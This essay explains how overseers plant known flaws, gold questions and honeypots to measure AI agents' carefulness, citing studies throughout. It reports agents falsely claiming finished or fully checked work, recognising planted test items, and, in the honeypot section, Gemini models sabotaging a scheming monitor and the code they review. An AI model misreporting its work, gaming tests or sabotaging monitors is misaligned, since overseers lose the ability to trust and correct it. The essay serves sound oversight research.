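# Planted test items for estimating how careful AI agents are

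## Why an agent's care is hard to see, and what planted items add

Planted items are pieces of work with known right answers that an overseer mixes into an AI agent's ordinary work to estimate how careful the agent is. An AI agent here is a language model that carries out a task by itself, opening files, running commands and calling other software. People give these agents long clerical and programming jobs and often read only the agent's summary.

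Suppose a firm asks an agent to check 1,000 supplier invoices against the purchase orders and bank records, and to flag any mismatch in the amounts. The agent reports that it found no problems. A careful agent would send that report if the invoices were all in order, but so would an agent that opened forty of them and guessed the rest. If each invoice independently has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error, a perfect checker will report no problems about 37% of the time. An agent that checks a random half will do so about 61% of the time, and an agent that checks nothing will always do so. A clean report is therefore slight evidence of carelessness, but an agent that checks nothing is less than three times as likely to send one as a perfect checker. In practice the firm does not know the error rate either, so it cannot do even this calculation with confidence.

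Now the firm adds twenty invoices of its own to the stack, each with a wrong amount that it has recorded. The full sequence the agent processes is the *work stream*. The firm's twenty invoices are *planted items*, and the 1,000 real ones are *ordinary items*, whose right response nobody knows in advance. The wrong amount on a planted invoice is a *seeded flaw*, while an error that a supplier or clerk made by accident is a *natural flaw*. If the agent flags 13 of the twenty planted invoices, its *catch rate* is 65% and its *miss rate* is 35%. Flagging a correct invoice is a *false alarm*. The firm has to count false alarms too, because an agent could reach a perfect catch rate by flagging all 1,020 invoices. To do so, it can plant some invoices that it knows are correct. When the agent flags an ordinary invoice, someone has to check whether the invoice contains a natural flaw or the flag is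 a false alarm.

### Care and ability

Carefulness here means doing the checks that one is able to do. An agent that cannot convert currencies will miss a wrong amount in Swiss francs however hard it tries. An agent that can convert them and doesn't bother will miss the same amount. The miss rate counts both, so an overseer who wants to measure care needs a separate test of ability, and the obvious one is to hand the agent that single invoice and ask whether the figures agree. If it answers correctly there and misses the error in the stack, it had the basic skill. (Whether losing the thread at invoice 800 is carelessness or a limit of ability is partly a matter of definition. For most purposes the firm will care about it either way.)

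Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built this kind of test into five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. They planted one to four defects in each job. Before the main runs, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported every defect, and stopped reporting each one once they repaired it. They also kept each set of files small enough for every model to take in at once, but agents still left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models. A file counted as read if even one distinctive line from it had appeared in front of the agent. Most of the missed defects were ones for which the agent had not seen all the necessary lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all those lines had appeared in front of them, and 1.8% otherwise.

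The misses that remain are harder to classify. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty mathematical proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model had restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently describing the proof it expected to find. Smyth and colleagues suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model may have recognized the proof instead of checking it. One model's success in finding a defect in isolation also does not show that another model could have found it, so an overseer should repeat the ability test for each agent.

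### What the finished work and the agent's report leave out

Grading the finished work can miss carelessness, because a skipped check leaves no trace when there was nothing to find. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in simulated airline customer service. The airline's policy allows a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking. When a customer says he booked this morning, the agent should look up the booking date, but some agents cancel without checking. If he told the truth, the final database is correct, and a benchmark that compares it with the expected one records a success.

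Their metric measures whether the agent looked up the facts it needed before each action that changed a record. A program called ToolGuard first turns the written policy into short pieces of code, attached to each such action, that look up the facts the policy depends on. For a cancellation, the code fetches the booking and reads its date. The researchers replay this code with the details the agent used, note each lookup, and search the earlier conversation for the same lookup or another that would have returned the same fact. If they find none, the agent acted without the information it needed. A run counts as a near miss, or latent failure, if the agent did this but the final database is still correct.

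Six models each worked through 50 tasks four times. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed any record, and 4% to 8.5% of all runs. The first range is more informative because an agent that changes nothing has no such check to skip. It still slightly understates the problem, because its denominator includes runs that ended in the wrong state, which by definition cannot be near misses. The check agents most often skipped was looking up a flight's status before moving a passenger onto it. Missing tools do not explain the omissions, since the agents had tools for all these lookups, including two that the researchers added because the benchmark lacked them.

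The detector seems sound in the testing done so far. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the version used for the main results agreed with every label, but a version with search code from a different model raised many false alarms. The results come from one benchmark and mostly 2025 models, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied a broader standard to a related benchmark and judged 27% to 78% of its reported successes procedurally faulty. That count includes misquoted policies and disregarded customer preferences as well as skipped checks, and a language model did the judging, so it is not a rate of carelessness in the sense used here.

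An agent's own account of its work is no substitute for checking it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real session in which a developer asked an agent to verify item by item that a feature was complete. The agent answered that all ten tasks were in place. In the next message, the developer reported a crash caused by the lack of a database column that the feature needed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

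The gap matters most when the agent claims a complete check. Among the incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' study, agents claimed full coverage in 52.8% and didn't mention the missing coverage in another 27.5%. In runs with a false claim of full coverage, agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where they had touched every file. The researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, and they warn against applying these rates to agents' work in general.

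### Greenblatt's account and the reply

Ryan Greenblatt describes the same habits first-hand and in detail in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post based mostly on his work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 in particular would stop early and send back a long list of accomplishments that implied it had finished. It tended to leave out the harder parts, where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was done. He once asked it to convert a body of code to asynchronous operation, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but left the program using the old ones and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. When asked whether it had actually done the conversion, the model said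 it had not.

That last exchange recurs in the post, and it bears on the difference between care and ability. Greenblatt had models build a dataset of questions that should each take several steps to answer, but the questions in the first version gave away an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a tidy sample without mentioning the problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it named the problem at once. The model could evidently do the check, but either it hadn't done so earlier or it hadn't thought the result worth mentioning.

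Greenblatt says that for many of his examples he cannot tell how much of the cause is a misdirected drive and how much is a lack of ability. He also pushes the models harder than most people do, with long autonomous runs on very difficult tasks, and he expects fewer such problems in closely supervised programming. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparably demanding work. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work so hard to check that experts disagree about its quality.

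The main reply, in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, came from an employee of an AI company who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned". The commenter accepted the observations and now thinks such behaviour is more common than they had believed, but disagreed about what kind of fault it is. In the commenter's view, the models follow simple habits that served them well in training on easily checked tasks, and make only a superficial effort elsewhere. The commenter thinks they do not scheme against their overseers or strategically hide mistakes, and will generally admit a mistake when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including the point about admissions. He was less sure that no current model reasons about how to satisfy its graders during training, and he doubted that anyone would know if concealment happened at a very low rate.

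For someone who only wants the invoices checked, both accounts describe the same defect, but they have different implications for planted items. An agent that skims out of habit should skim a planted invoice much as it does a real one, whereas an agent that reasons about its graders has a motive to look for the plants.

### What a planted item adds

An overseer can learn more from a log of the agent's actions than from its report, and several of the studies above use such logs. But a log can show that the agent opened an invoice without showing whether it compared the figures. The near-miss metric also needs a written policy precise enough to turn into code, which few jobs have. A planted item tests the whole process from opening the file to reporting the error, even if the overseer doesn't know what steps a proper check involves. The overseer also knows how many planted flaws there were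 to find, whereas the number of flaws in ordinary work is unknown.

The idea has three older sources. The most direct is the *gold question* of paid crowdsourcing, in which a company splits a large job, such as labelling images, into thousands of small tasks for online workers. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call gold questions the most commonly used quality control technique in crowdsourcing. The company mixes a small set of tasks with known answers into the rest and uses each worker's accuracy on them to estimate that worker's overall accuracy. Gold questions have to look like the other tasks, and they are expensive because experts usually write the answers and the company pays workers to answer questions it already has answers to. Testing an AI agent this way requires computing time instead of wages, but someone must still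 make the items.

Software engineers had a similar idea decades earlier. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) describes a method due to Mills in which engineers insert known errors into a program at random, then test it for both those errors and the program's own. If the testers find half of the inserted errors, they have presumably found about half of the others too, and can estimate how many remain. The logic comes from biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Mills used the counts to learn about the program, but an overseer of AI agents can also use them to judge how careful the tester is.

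The term *honeypot* comes from computer security, where it means a decoy server, account or file. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and false alarms are rare. For an AI agent, a honeypot is a planted opportunity to misbehave or cut a corner. In the invoice job, it could be a command that marks every remaining invoice as reconciled, which the instructions forbid the agent to use. A honeypot reveals a prohibited action, whereas a seeded flaw reveals an omission. An agent that leaves the command alone may still be skimming the invoices, so passing this test is rather weak evidence of care.

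### The assumption of equal treatment

Each of these uses assumes that the agent is as likely to miss a planted flaw as a natural one. If it isn't, the 35% in the invoice example applies only to the twenty invoices that the firm made up.

The assumption can fail even when the agent suspects nothing and isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the firm plants wrong totals, which are easy to check, but most of the natural flaws are duplicate bills from suppliers with two names, the estimated miss rate will be too low. Greenblatt has observed that models skip the parts that are hardest to verify, so this is a practical concern.

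It can also fail because the agent recognises the planted items, a form of what researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Smyth and colleagues tried to limit this with neutral instructions, and they note that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the measured rates are a lower bound. Suppose the agent recognises 16 of a firm's twenty planted invoices and checks those properly, but misses half of the flaws in everything else, including two of the remaining four planted invoices. The firm would calculate a miss rate of 10% for an agent that misses half of the real errors, and it could not detect the discrepancy from the twenty results.

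## Choosing what kind of item to plant

The firm in the invoice example planted wrong amounts. It could have planted other kinds of items, but not all of them measure care. The kind of item also affects how much work the overseer has to do beforehand and what they can infer from a miss.

### Ordinary tasks with known answers

The simplest planted item is an ordinary task whose correct answer the overseer already knows. Suppose an agent sorts a company's incoming emails into complaints, refund requests and general questions. An experienced clerk sorts sixty emails in advance, and the company mixes them in with the day's other emails. These sixty emails are gold questions, used to test an agent instead of a human worker.

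If the agent files a refund request under general questions, the company doesn't know why. The agent may have read only the subject line, or read the whole email and misunderstood it. The clerk may also have been wrong. A right answer is fairly weak evidence of care by itself, since an agent that guesses among three categories will be right about a third of the time.

Checco and colleagues list five properties that a set of gold questions should have:

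1. The set is small, to limit its cost.
2. A worker sees the same question rarely or only once.
3. Each question has an objective and unambiguous answer.
4. In multiple-choice work, the right answers are spread evenly over the options, so that workers don't come to expect one of them.
5. The questions resemble the ordinary ones in content and form.

Keeping the set small conflicts with everything else on the list. Suppose the company runs fifty batches of email a month and wants twenty planted emails in each, which makes 1,000 placements. With a set of sixty, each email appears about 17 times. If each may appear only once, the clerk has to sort 1,000 emails, which takes fifty hours instead of three at three minutes apiece. Spreading the set evenly across kinds of email adds more work. If 5% of real emails are refund requests, the clerk will read about 400 emails to find twenty. To ensure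 unambiguous answers, a second clerk has to sort the same emails, and the company discards any they disagree on. The set also has to resemble current work, so the company must replace old emails when its products change. Generating gold questions by program reduces the work, but they still have to look like real work items.

Planting only emails with clear answers also makes the planted set less like the real mail. The emails that two clerks disagree about are probably the hard ones, so without them the set is too easy and the estimated error rate will be too low.

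### Seeded flaws in the material

Seeded flaws suit jobs in which the agent has to notice something nobody asked it about. For example, an agent might have to write a sales summary from a folder of spreadsheets, one of which has a March total that doesn't match the rows above it.

The form of a flaw strongly affects how often agents notice it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, placed a layer of software between six models and their tools for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, this layer interfered with one tool call. In some of these trials, the agent received an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others, it received a wrong value in the right format, such as a number altered by 20% to 60% or a list with an entry missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a plausible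 wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had altered nothing. Some of those reports concerned genuine errors in the simulated software, but agents probably recognised the altered value less often than 58.8% implies. An overseer who plants an unreadable file will therefore learn mainly that agents react to error messages.

A wrong value also has to contradict something the agent can see. If the overseer alters a share price and no other document gives the price, even a perfect checker would accept it. The spreadsheet with the bad total is a better item because the agent can work out the correct total from the rows above.

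Even then, agents often fail to use the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that had gone wrong, and in 68 of them (72%) the record contained evidence against the mistake before its effects appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined thirty runs in which one model failed a task with an altered input after completing the original version. The model rarely questioned the alteration. Both studies looked at failures, so neither gives a miss rate for agents' work in general.

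According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), agents frequently work out the right answer without pointing out the wrong claim they were given. The overseer should therefore check both whether the sales summary uses the correct March figure and whether the agent reported the discrepancy. The study also found that models are much less likely to flag a wrong claim when it appears as their own earlier reasoning than when the same words come from outside. An agent's catch rate for flaws in incoming spreadsheets may therefore be a poor measure of how well it catches its own mistakes.

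The flaw should also be one that the job requires the agent to find. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists looked for nodules in lung scans. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last case. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking confirmed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. They could obviously have recognised a gorilla, but they were looking for nodules. Similarly, if the firm asks an agent to compare invoice amounts and plants a wrong postal address, a miss is poor evidence that the agent compared the amounts carelessly.

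### Attention checks

An attention check is an item whose only purpose is to show whether someone read the instructions or the material. Survey researchers use them because opinions have no right answers to test. Pei, Mayer and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Please*, describe two common forms. An instructed-response item sits among the ordinary questions and tells the respondent which option to click. An instructional manipulation check puts a long introduction before an ordinary question, such as which words describe the respondent's mood. The introduction tells respondents to ignore that question and tick "none of the above", so any other answer shows that they skimmed it. For an agent, the equivalent might be a line on page 30 of a contract that asks the reviewer to put the code 4471 in the report.

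Language models are very good at passing attention checks. Pei and colleagues trained a small neural network on general question answering, and it passed 75.65% of 115 attention checks, compared with about 20% for random clicking. Five years later, Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reported that an automated respondent had a 99.8% pass rate on a range of data-quality checks over 6,000 trials.

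An agent can pass attention checks while leaving work undone. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) had three small models fill in an online survey 600 times in total. In half of the runs, the models could move on without answering every question, and some of them skipped questions. All three still passed the attention checks on both pages of questions in every completed run.

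A person who skims skips whole lines, so missing one line suggests that they missed others. A language model processes all the text that the software gives it, and its developers trained it to act on explicit instructions. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) makes a similar point about surveys: the checks worked when the main concern was human error, but language models reliably parse complex instructions. Comparing a price in clause 12 with a schedule in an appendix takes separate work, and no line in the contract tells the agent to do it. If the code 4471 appears in the report, the overseer knows that the agent read that line, but not whether it checked the contract.

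Failing an attention check is ambiguous too. An agent that leaves out the code may be working as intended, because developers try to make agents ignore instructions hidden in documents, which attackers use to take control of them. An attention check can still show that a file reached the agent, which is useful because agents often left files unread in Smyth and colleagues' study. But a log of opened files usually provides the same information without planting anything.

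### Items that depend on a required step

For subjective tasks, Kittur, Chi and Suh suggested adding a question that has a verifiable answer and takes as much effort to answer correctly as the whole task. Checco and colleagues cite this as a way to check work that has no single right answer. An overseer can apply the same idea to an agent by choosing a step that careful work requires and planting an item that the agent will get wrong if it skips that step.

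In the simulated airline from the previous section, agents that cancelled a booking without looking up its date weren't caught if the customer told the truth. The overseer could plant a customer who booked three days ago, says he booked this morning, and has no other grounds for cancelling. An agent that skips the lookup will make a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the overseer will see it in the final database. As with the invoices, some of the planted customers must be honest, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everyone.

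An item meant to test whether an agent consults a record fails if the agent can find the answer another way. Panda and colleagues asked respondents to choose between two pictures, which should have required looking at them. Their text-only models couldn't see the pictures but usually chose correctly, because the page's code contained descriptions and filenames that revealed the answer. When the researchers replaced these with meaningless labels, the models' accuracy fell to near chance. An overseer can use the same control before planting an item by removing the record and confirming that the agent then does no better than guessing.

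A miss usually means that the agent skipped the step, but it may have performed the step and ignored the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which a verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A log of the agent's actions can distinguish these cases. A pass is good evidence about one step on one item. An agent that always looks up booking dates may still move passengers onto flights without checking whether those flights are running, so the overseer needs a separate item for each step that matters.

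### Honeypots

Honeypots measure willingness to misbehave rather than carefulness. For example, Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, May 2026) tested Gemini models on coding tasks in the real codebases that Google uses for alignment research, the study of how to keep AI systems acting as people intend.

In code review tasks, a model received a series of changes to a safety codebase, checked them for errors, fixed bugs and suggested improvements. In agentic coding tasks, it carried out work such as adding a feature, in an isolated environment with the usual developer tools. Both kinds of task gave the model a chance to sabotage the code while appearing to do its job. For example, one review included an upgrade to the model that Google's researchers use to detect scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own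 goals. The model under test would have a reason to weaken this monitor if it wanted to avoid oversight, but not if it was simply reviewing the code.

The task already contained the opportunity, so the researchers didn't insert any vulnerabilities. DeepMind's post on the work, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, explains that many of the more artificial tests put a model in an extreme situation, such as imminent shutdown with no harmless option. A model may then misbehave because it is following instructions or playing a role, and models increasingly recognise such situations as tests. Real tasks in real code largely avoid both problems.

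None of the three Gemini models schemed without added prompts. The researchers then tried prompts that gave a model a hidden goal, such as legal personhood for language models, and "agency" prompts that encouraged it to consider its situation or pursue goals more actively. With agency prompts alone, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten versions. When the researchers gave that model both a hidden goal and an agency prompt, it schemed and sabotaged more often on every honeypot than in the baseline runs. A honeypot that no model ever takes might be a bad test, but this result showed that these honeypots could detect scheming.

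The team's companion study, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), used simulations instead of real code. It ran Gemini models through 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. Much of the misbehaviour came from models role-playing in scenes they took for fiction, or pursuing an assigned goal past limits the user hadn't stated. In one scenario, a model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Lindner and colleagues found that more realistic scenarios and fewer nudges generally brought the rate close to zero. If an overseer writes a dramatic honeypot, any sabotage it records may therefore be an effect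 of the drama.

To measure how carefully the Gemini models reviewed the code, someone would have to plant ordinary bugs in the changes and count how many the models found. A honeypot that offers a shortcut comes closer to measuring care. For example, if the agent in the invoice job uses the forbidden command to mark all remaining invoices as reconciled, it has also skipped checking them.

### Separating care from ability

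When an agent misses a flaw, the overseer can test whether it could have caught the flaw by running the same item again in a fresh session and telling the agent to look for that flaw. For example, if the planted invoice uses a different currency from its purchase order, the overseer tells the agent to check whether the two currencies match.

A general request for more care isn't enough to test whether agents can find flaws. Kraishan added a line to the prompt that asked agents to check each tool result, and their detection rate didn't change, though this was tried with only one pair of related models. An overseer who used that line as an ability test might conclude that the agents couldn't find the flaws, when they might have found them if told what to look for.

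Suppose an agent catches 70 of 100 planted flaws in the work stream, and 95 of the same 100 when the overseer asks about each one directly. Its miss rate in the stream is 30%. It misses 5 flaws even when told what to look for, so about 5 of the 30 percentage points reflect lack of ability and the other 25 reflect lack of care. The agent therefore missed 25 of the 95 flaws it could find, or about 26%.

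This calculation assumes that the agent, when asked directly, could find every flaw it caught in the stream, but results vary between attempts. For example, the agent might have caught 68 flaws both times, 2 only in the stream and 27 only when asked, and missed 3 both times. The totals would still be 70 and 95, but the 25-point gap would be a net difference between two noisy results. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task without any planted fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the overseer should repeat both versions several times before classifying any single miss.

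Direct questions can also make an agent look more able than it is, because an agent told to look for a currency mismatch may report one whether or not it exists. The overseer should therefore ask the same question about correct invoices. If the agent reports a mismatch in half of those, it may be able to find only 90 of the 100 flaws and have guessed right on 5 of the other 10. The part of the miss rate due to lack of care would then be about 20 points instead of 25, assuming that the agent made no such guesses in the stream. The overseer could also underestimate the agent's ability, because an agent can be careless when answering a direct question.

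The result of the second run also depends on how many invoices the agent sees at once. If the agent finds 95 flaws when it sees each invoice alone but only 85 when it has the full stack and the same specific instruction, the extra 10 misses come from the size of the job. The overseer should decide how to count those misses before comparing agents.

| What the overseer wants to know | Item to use | What else could explain a miss |
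|---|---|---|
| How accurate the agent is on routine tasks | Ordinary tasks with known answers | Lack of ability, or a mistake in the answer key |
| What share of errors the agent finds in its material | Seeded flaws, with correct items to count false alarms | Lack of ability, or a flaw that the agent noticed but didn't report |
| Whether a file or instruction reached the agent | An attention check, or a log of opened files | The agent ignored the instruction as a possible attack |
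| Whether the agent performs a particular check | An item that depends on that step | The agent performed the step and ignored the result |
| Whether the agent will take a forbidden opportunity | A honeypot, where a failure means taking the opportunity | Role-play, or a prompt that nudged the agent |
| How much of a miss rate comes from lack of care | The same items again, with an instruction that names the flaw | Random variation, or carelessness in the second run |

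## Making flaws that resemble real ones

If an overseer invents errors from scratch, most will be of the kind that comes to mind easily, such as a wrong total, and agents will probably find those easily too. Errors that people have actually made in the same job are a better model. An overseer can turn them into planted items in seven steps:

1. Collect real errors from past work, using corrections, complaints and earlier audits.
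2. Sort them into classes by what went wrong, and count each class.
3. Choose a source item that someone has confirmed to be correct.
4. Alter it to reproduce one class of error.
5. Confirm that the altered item is wrong and that it contains no other error.
6. Remove traces of the edit.
7. Rate how hard the flaw is to find.

CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company, automated much of this in 2011. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues describe a program that took records the company knew were correct and put a known type of error into each. For example, it could change the city in a correct restaurant listing. A worker who approved the altered listing had evidently not checked the address. Because the error was already known, no expert had to write the answer.

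The program sampled the types of error evenly, so that common types didn't crowd out rare ones. It also sampled source records without replacement, so that workers didn't keep seeing the same record. Even sampling lets the overseer learn roughly the same amount about each type, but the unweighted average over all types isn't an estimate for real work, where some types are much more common than others.

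Workers could contest a gold question they thought was wrong. This matters because a program that plants errors can accidentally produce a correct item. For example, a program might change the city in a restaurant's listing, but the altered listing may be correct if the restaurant belongs to a chain with a branch in the new city. An AI agent is less likely to contest a question, so the overseer should read the agent's reasons whenever it fails a planted item.

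### A unit error from start to finish

Suppose an Irish delivery company has an agent write a quarterly report on its vans from a workbook. One sheet gives the kilometres driven by vans from each of eight depots, and another gives the fuel used. The vans at the Belfast depot record miles, so a clerk converts those figures before entering them.

The company goes through two years of corrected reports and finds 30 errors. Twelve are figures from the wrong month, nine are wrong units, six are vans counted twice and three are missing depots. The company decides to reproduce one of the unit errors, in which the clerk had typed Belfast's miles into the kilometre column without converting them.

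The company starts with last spring's workbook, which an accountant has checked against the depots' records. Belfast's vans drove 60,320 miles (97,076 km) that quarter and used 9,700 litres of fuel. All eight depots together drove 600,000 km. An employee replaces Belfast's three monthly figures with the figures in miles but doesn't change the column heading. The company's reported total falls to 563,244 km, about 6% too low, and Belfast's calculated fuel use rises from 10.0 to 16.1 litres per 100 km.

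A careful agent can notice this in two ways. Belfast's fuel use now stands out, because the other depots use between 9 and 11 litres per 100 km. The folder also contains Belfast's original email, which labels the same numbers as miles. Without the email, the flaw would be a poor one, because Belfast's vans might really have used more fuel.

The employee then looks for a second inconsistency. The workbook calculates the quarterly total automatically, but someone typed the half-year total by hand, and it still includes the correct Belfast figures. An agent could find the mismatch by comparing the two totals, without thinking about units. In the clerk's original error, the wrong figure had carried through to the half-year total, so the employee changes that total too.

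A colleague who doesn't know what she changed rebuilds the report from the depots' records. He should find that only the Belfast figures are wrong. When he restores the kilometres, every total should match the accountant's version. Any other error he finds is either a mistake in her edit or one the accountant missed, and the company has to correct it before using the workbook.

Some traces of the edit are easy to overlook. The new cells may show a different number of decimal places, and the file's properties record who last saved it and when. Belfast's cells also now contain typed numbers instead of the usual conversion formula. The company should leave the typed numbers in place, because the clerk's original error left the same trace.

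To rate the difficulty, the company gives the workbook to ten fresh agents with the usual instructions. It gives the same workbook to ten more and asks them directly whether the Belfast figures are in kilometres. If four of the first ten and nine of the second ten find the error, agents can find it but often don't. If all of the first ten find it, the flaw won't distinguish careful agents from moderately careless ones. If no agent finds it even when asked, the folder may not contain enough evidence.

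The company also has to decide in advance what counts as catching the flaw. An agent that reports that Belfast's figures are in miles has caught it, but one that only remarks that Belfast's fuel use looks high has noticed a symptom and may think the vans are the cause.

### Four ways to make a flaw

All this takes several people's time for a single flaw, so most recent work leaves the editing to programs or language models.

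The easiest way to make flaws is to apply a fixed rule, as CrowdFlower did. Software engineers call this *mutation*. A program makes a small change to working code, such as swapping one operator for another, to produce a mutant. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, wrote 13 such rules, including one that removes a check for missing values, and applied them to eight code templates to make 100 test cases. The location of each bug is known, and anyone can reproduce the set exactly. But the bugs are small and isolated, and limited to the types someone wrote a rule for.

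A language model can write flaws to suit the material. Errors from a fixed list may have little to do with what a particular paper argues, so *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, has a model identify each paper's key claims and then write errors that undermine them. This produced more than 13,000 errors from 623 papers. Some models occasionally refused to write false science, and the researchers discarded those cases.

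Models also make predictable mistakes when they write flaws. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) mentions bugs that are too simple and programs that the model returned unchanged. *WitnessGym* (2026) addresses several such problems in the instructions for its bug-writing agent, which must make a localized, realistic change in the style of the existing code and leave the build and configuration files alone. The agent also must not claim success if it changed nothing or if the program failed for an unrelated reason.

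A localized change is easier to check, but many real errors aren't localized. According to *SWE-Hub* (2026), real software failures frequently come from interactions between modules, from particular configurations, or from one part of a program violating what another part assumes. *SWE-Hub* therefore includes a separate agent that breaks such assumptions. In the delivery company, the equivalent would be a depot that changes its reporting month without telling head office, even though each sheet would look fine by itself.

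The overseer can also reintroduce real past errors, for example by undoing a programmer's bug fix. These bugs are realistic because they actually occurred, but the supply is limited, and an agent may have seen the fix in its training data or may find it in the project's history. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) addresses the limited supply by training models on reversed fixes, so that they learn to introduce similar bugs elsewhere. Human raters preferred these bugs to those from a model that was simply told to edit code and insert a problem. Asking a model to rewrite existing code, and keeping the versions it got wrong by accident, also worked better than asking for a bug outright. Even so, only 72.2% of the bugs from the best rewriting setup were usable.

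That result suggests letting agents make their own mistakes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to think of a new feature for an existing program and add it without breaking anything. Whenever the finished feature made an existing test fail, they counted it as an unintentional bug. They also asked the same kind of agent to insert bugs on purpose, and compared both sets with two older collections. The table gives the share of bugs that three models fixed and the average number of files changed when each bug was introduced.

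| How the bug arose | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Files changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a human programmer's change | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% | 2.6 |
| Mostly rules and model rewrites | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% | 1.2 |
| An agent inserting a bug on purpose | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 1.3 |
| An agent adding a feature | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% | 4.2 |

The unintentional bugs were the hardest for two of the three models, while GPT-4o did worst on the deliberate ones. The unintentional bugs were also spread more evenly across types such as logic errors and faulty bookkeeping, which is closer to the spread in real projects. Their size was much less realistic. Adding a feature changed a net 416 lines on average, compared with about 6 for the real bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Some of the extra difficulty probably comes from searching through the new code.

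There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying these results to carefulness. First, the models received a description of each bug and had to fix it, whereas a careless agent's main problem is that it doesn't notice bugs. Second, every bug had to break an existing test, but the errors that survive in finished work are mostly ones that no test caught.

The delivery company could still use this idea. It could have an agent build twenty workbooks from the depots' records, have a person check them all, and keep the ones with mistakes. This takes more checking than deliberate edits do, because many of the workbooks will be correct. It makes the most sense if the agent under test will mainly review other agents' work, since these are the kinds of mistakes it will see.

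### Checking a flaw before using it

If a planted flaw isn't actually an error, a careful agent will look careless for not reporting it. This happened in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tests whether language models can review code that describes computer hardware. It began with 120 designs, each in a correct version that passed a simulated test and a buggy version that failed it. Six of the buggy versions turned out to do the same thing as the correct ones, and failed only because of quirks in how the simulator handled time. Those six made up 5% of the buggy versions but accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses across twelve models.

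The bad items had also made most models appear to share a weakness, missing 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. All of those apparent misses came from three of the six bad items. After Mahmud removed all six, every model still failed on one module, whose specification didn't match the supposedly correct version. If every agent fails an item, an overseer should first suspect that the item is flawed.

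*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this check for machine-learning code. An agent edits a working project, and a program runs the result. The program accepts the edits only if the project crashes or its score worsens by more than three times the standard deviation between runs. Where the researchers haven't measured that variation, the score must worsen by at least 10%. If the program rejects the edits, the agent gets up to five more attempts.

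A set of edits can still mix real bugs with harmless changes, so the program undoes the edits one by one until the score recovers, then applies each edit by itself to the clean project. If an edit has no effect on the score, the program marks it as a decoy, and the researchers don't expect anyone to fix it. This method works only where there is a score to measure, and it can discard a small flaw that matters. For the delivery company's workbook, researchers could similarly restore one figure at a time and recalculate the totals.

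Source items contain errors of their own, and a simple scoring program will count an agent's report of one as a false alarm. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of security flaws inserted into existing code, has this problem and acknowledges that it may hide how well models do on older code. The paper also warns that inserted flaws may bring sudden changes of style that a model can use as a cue.

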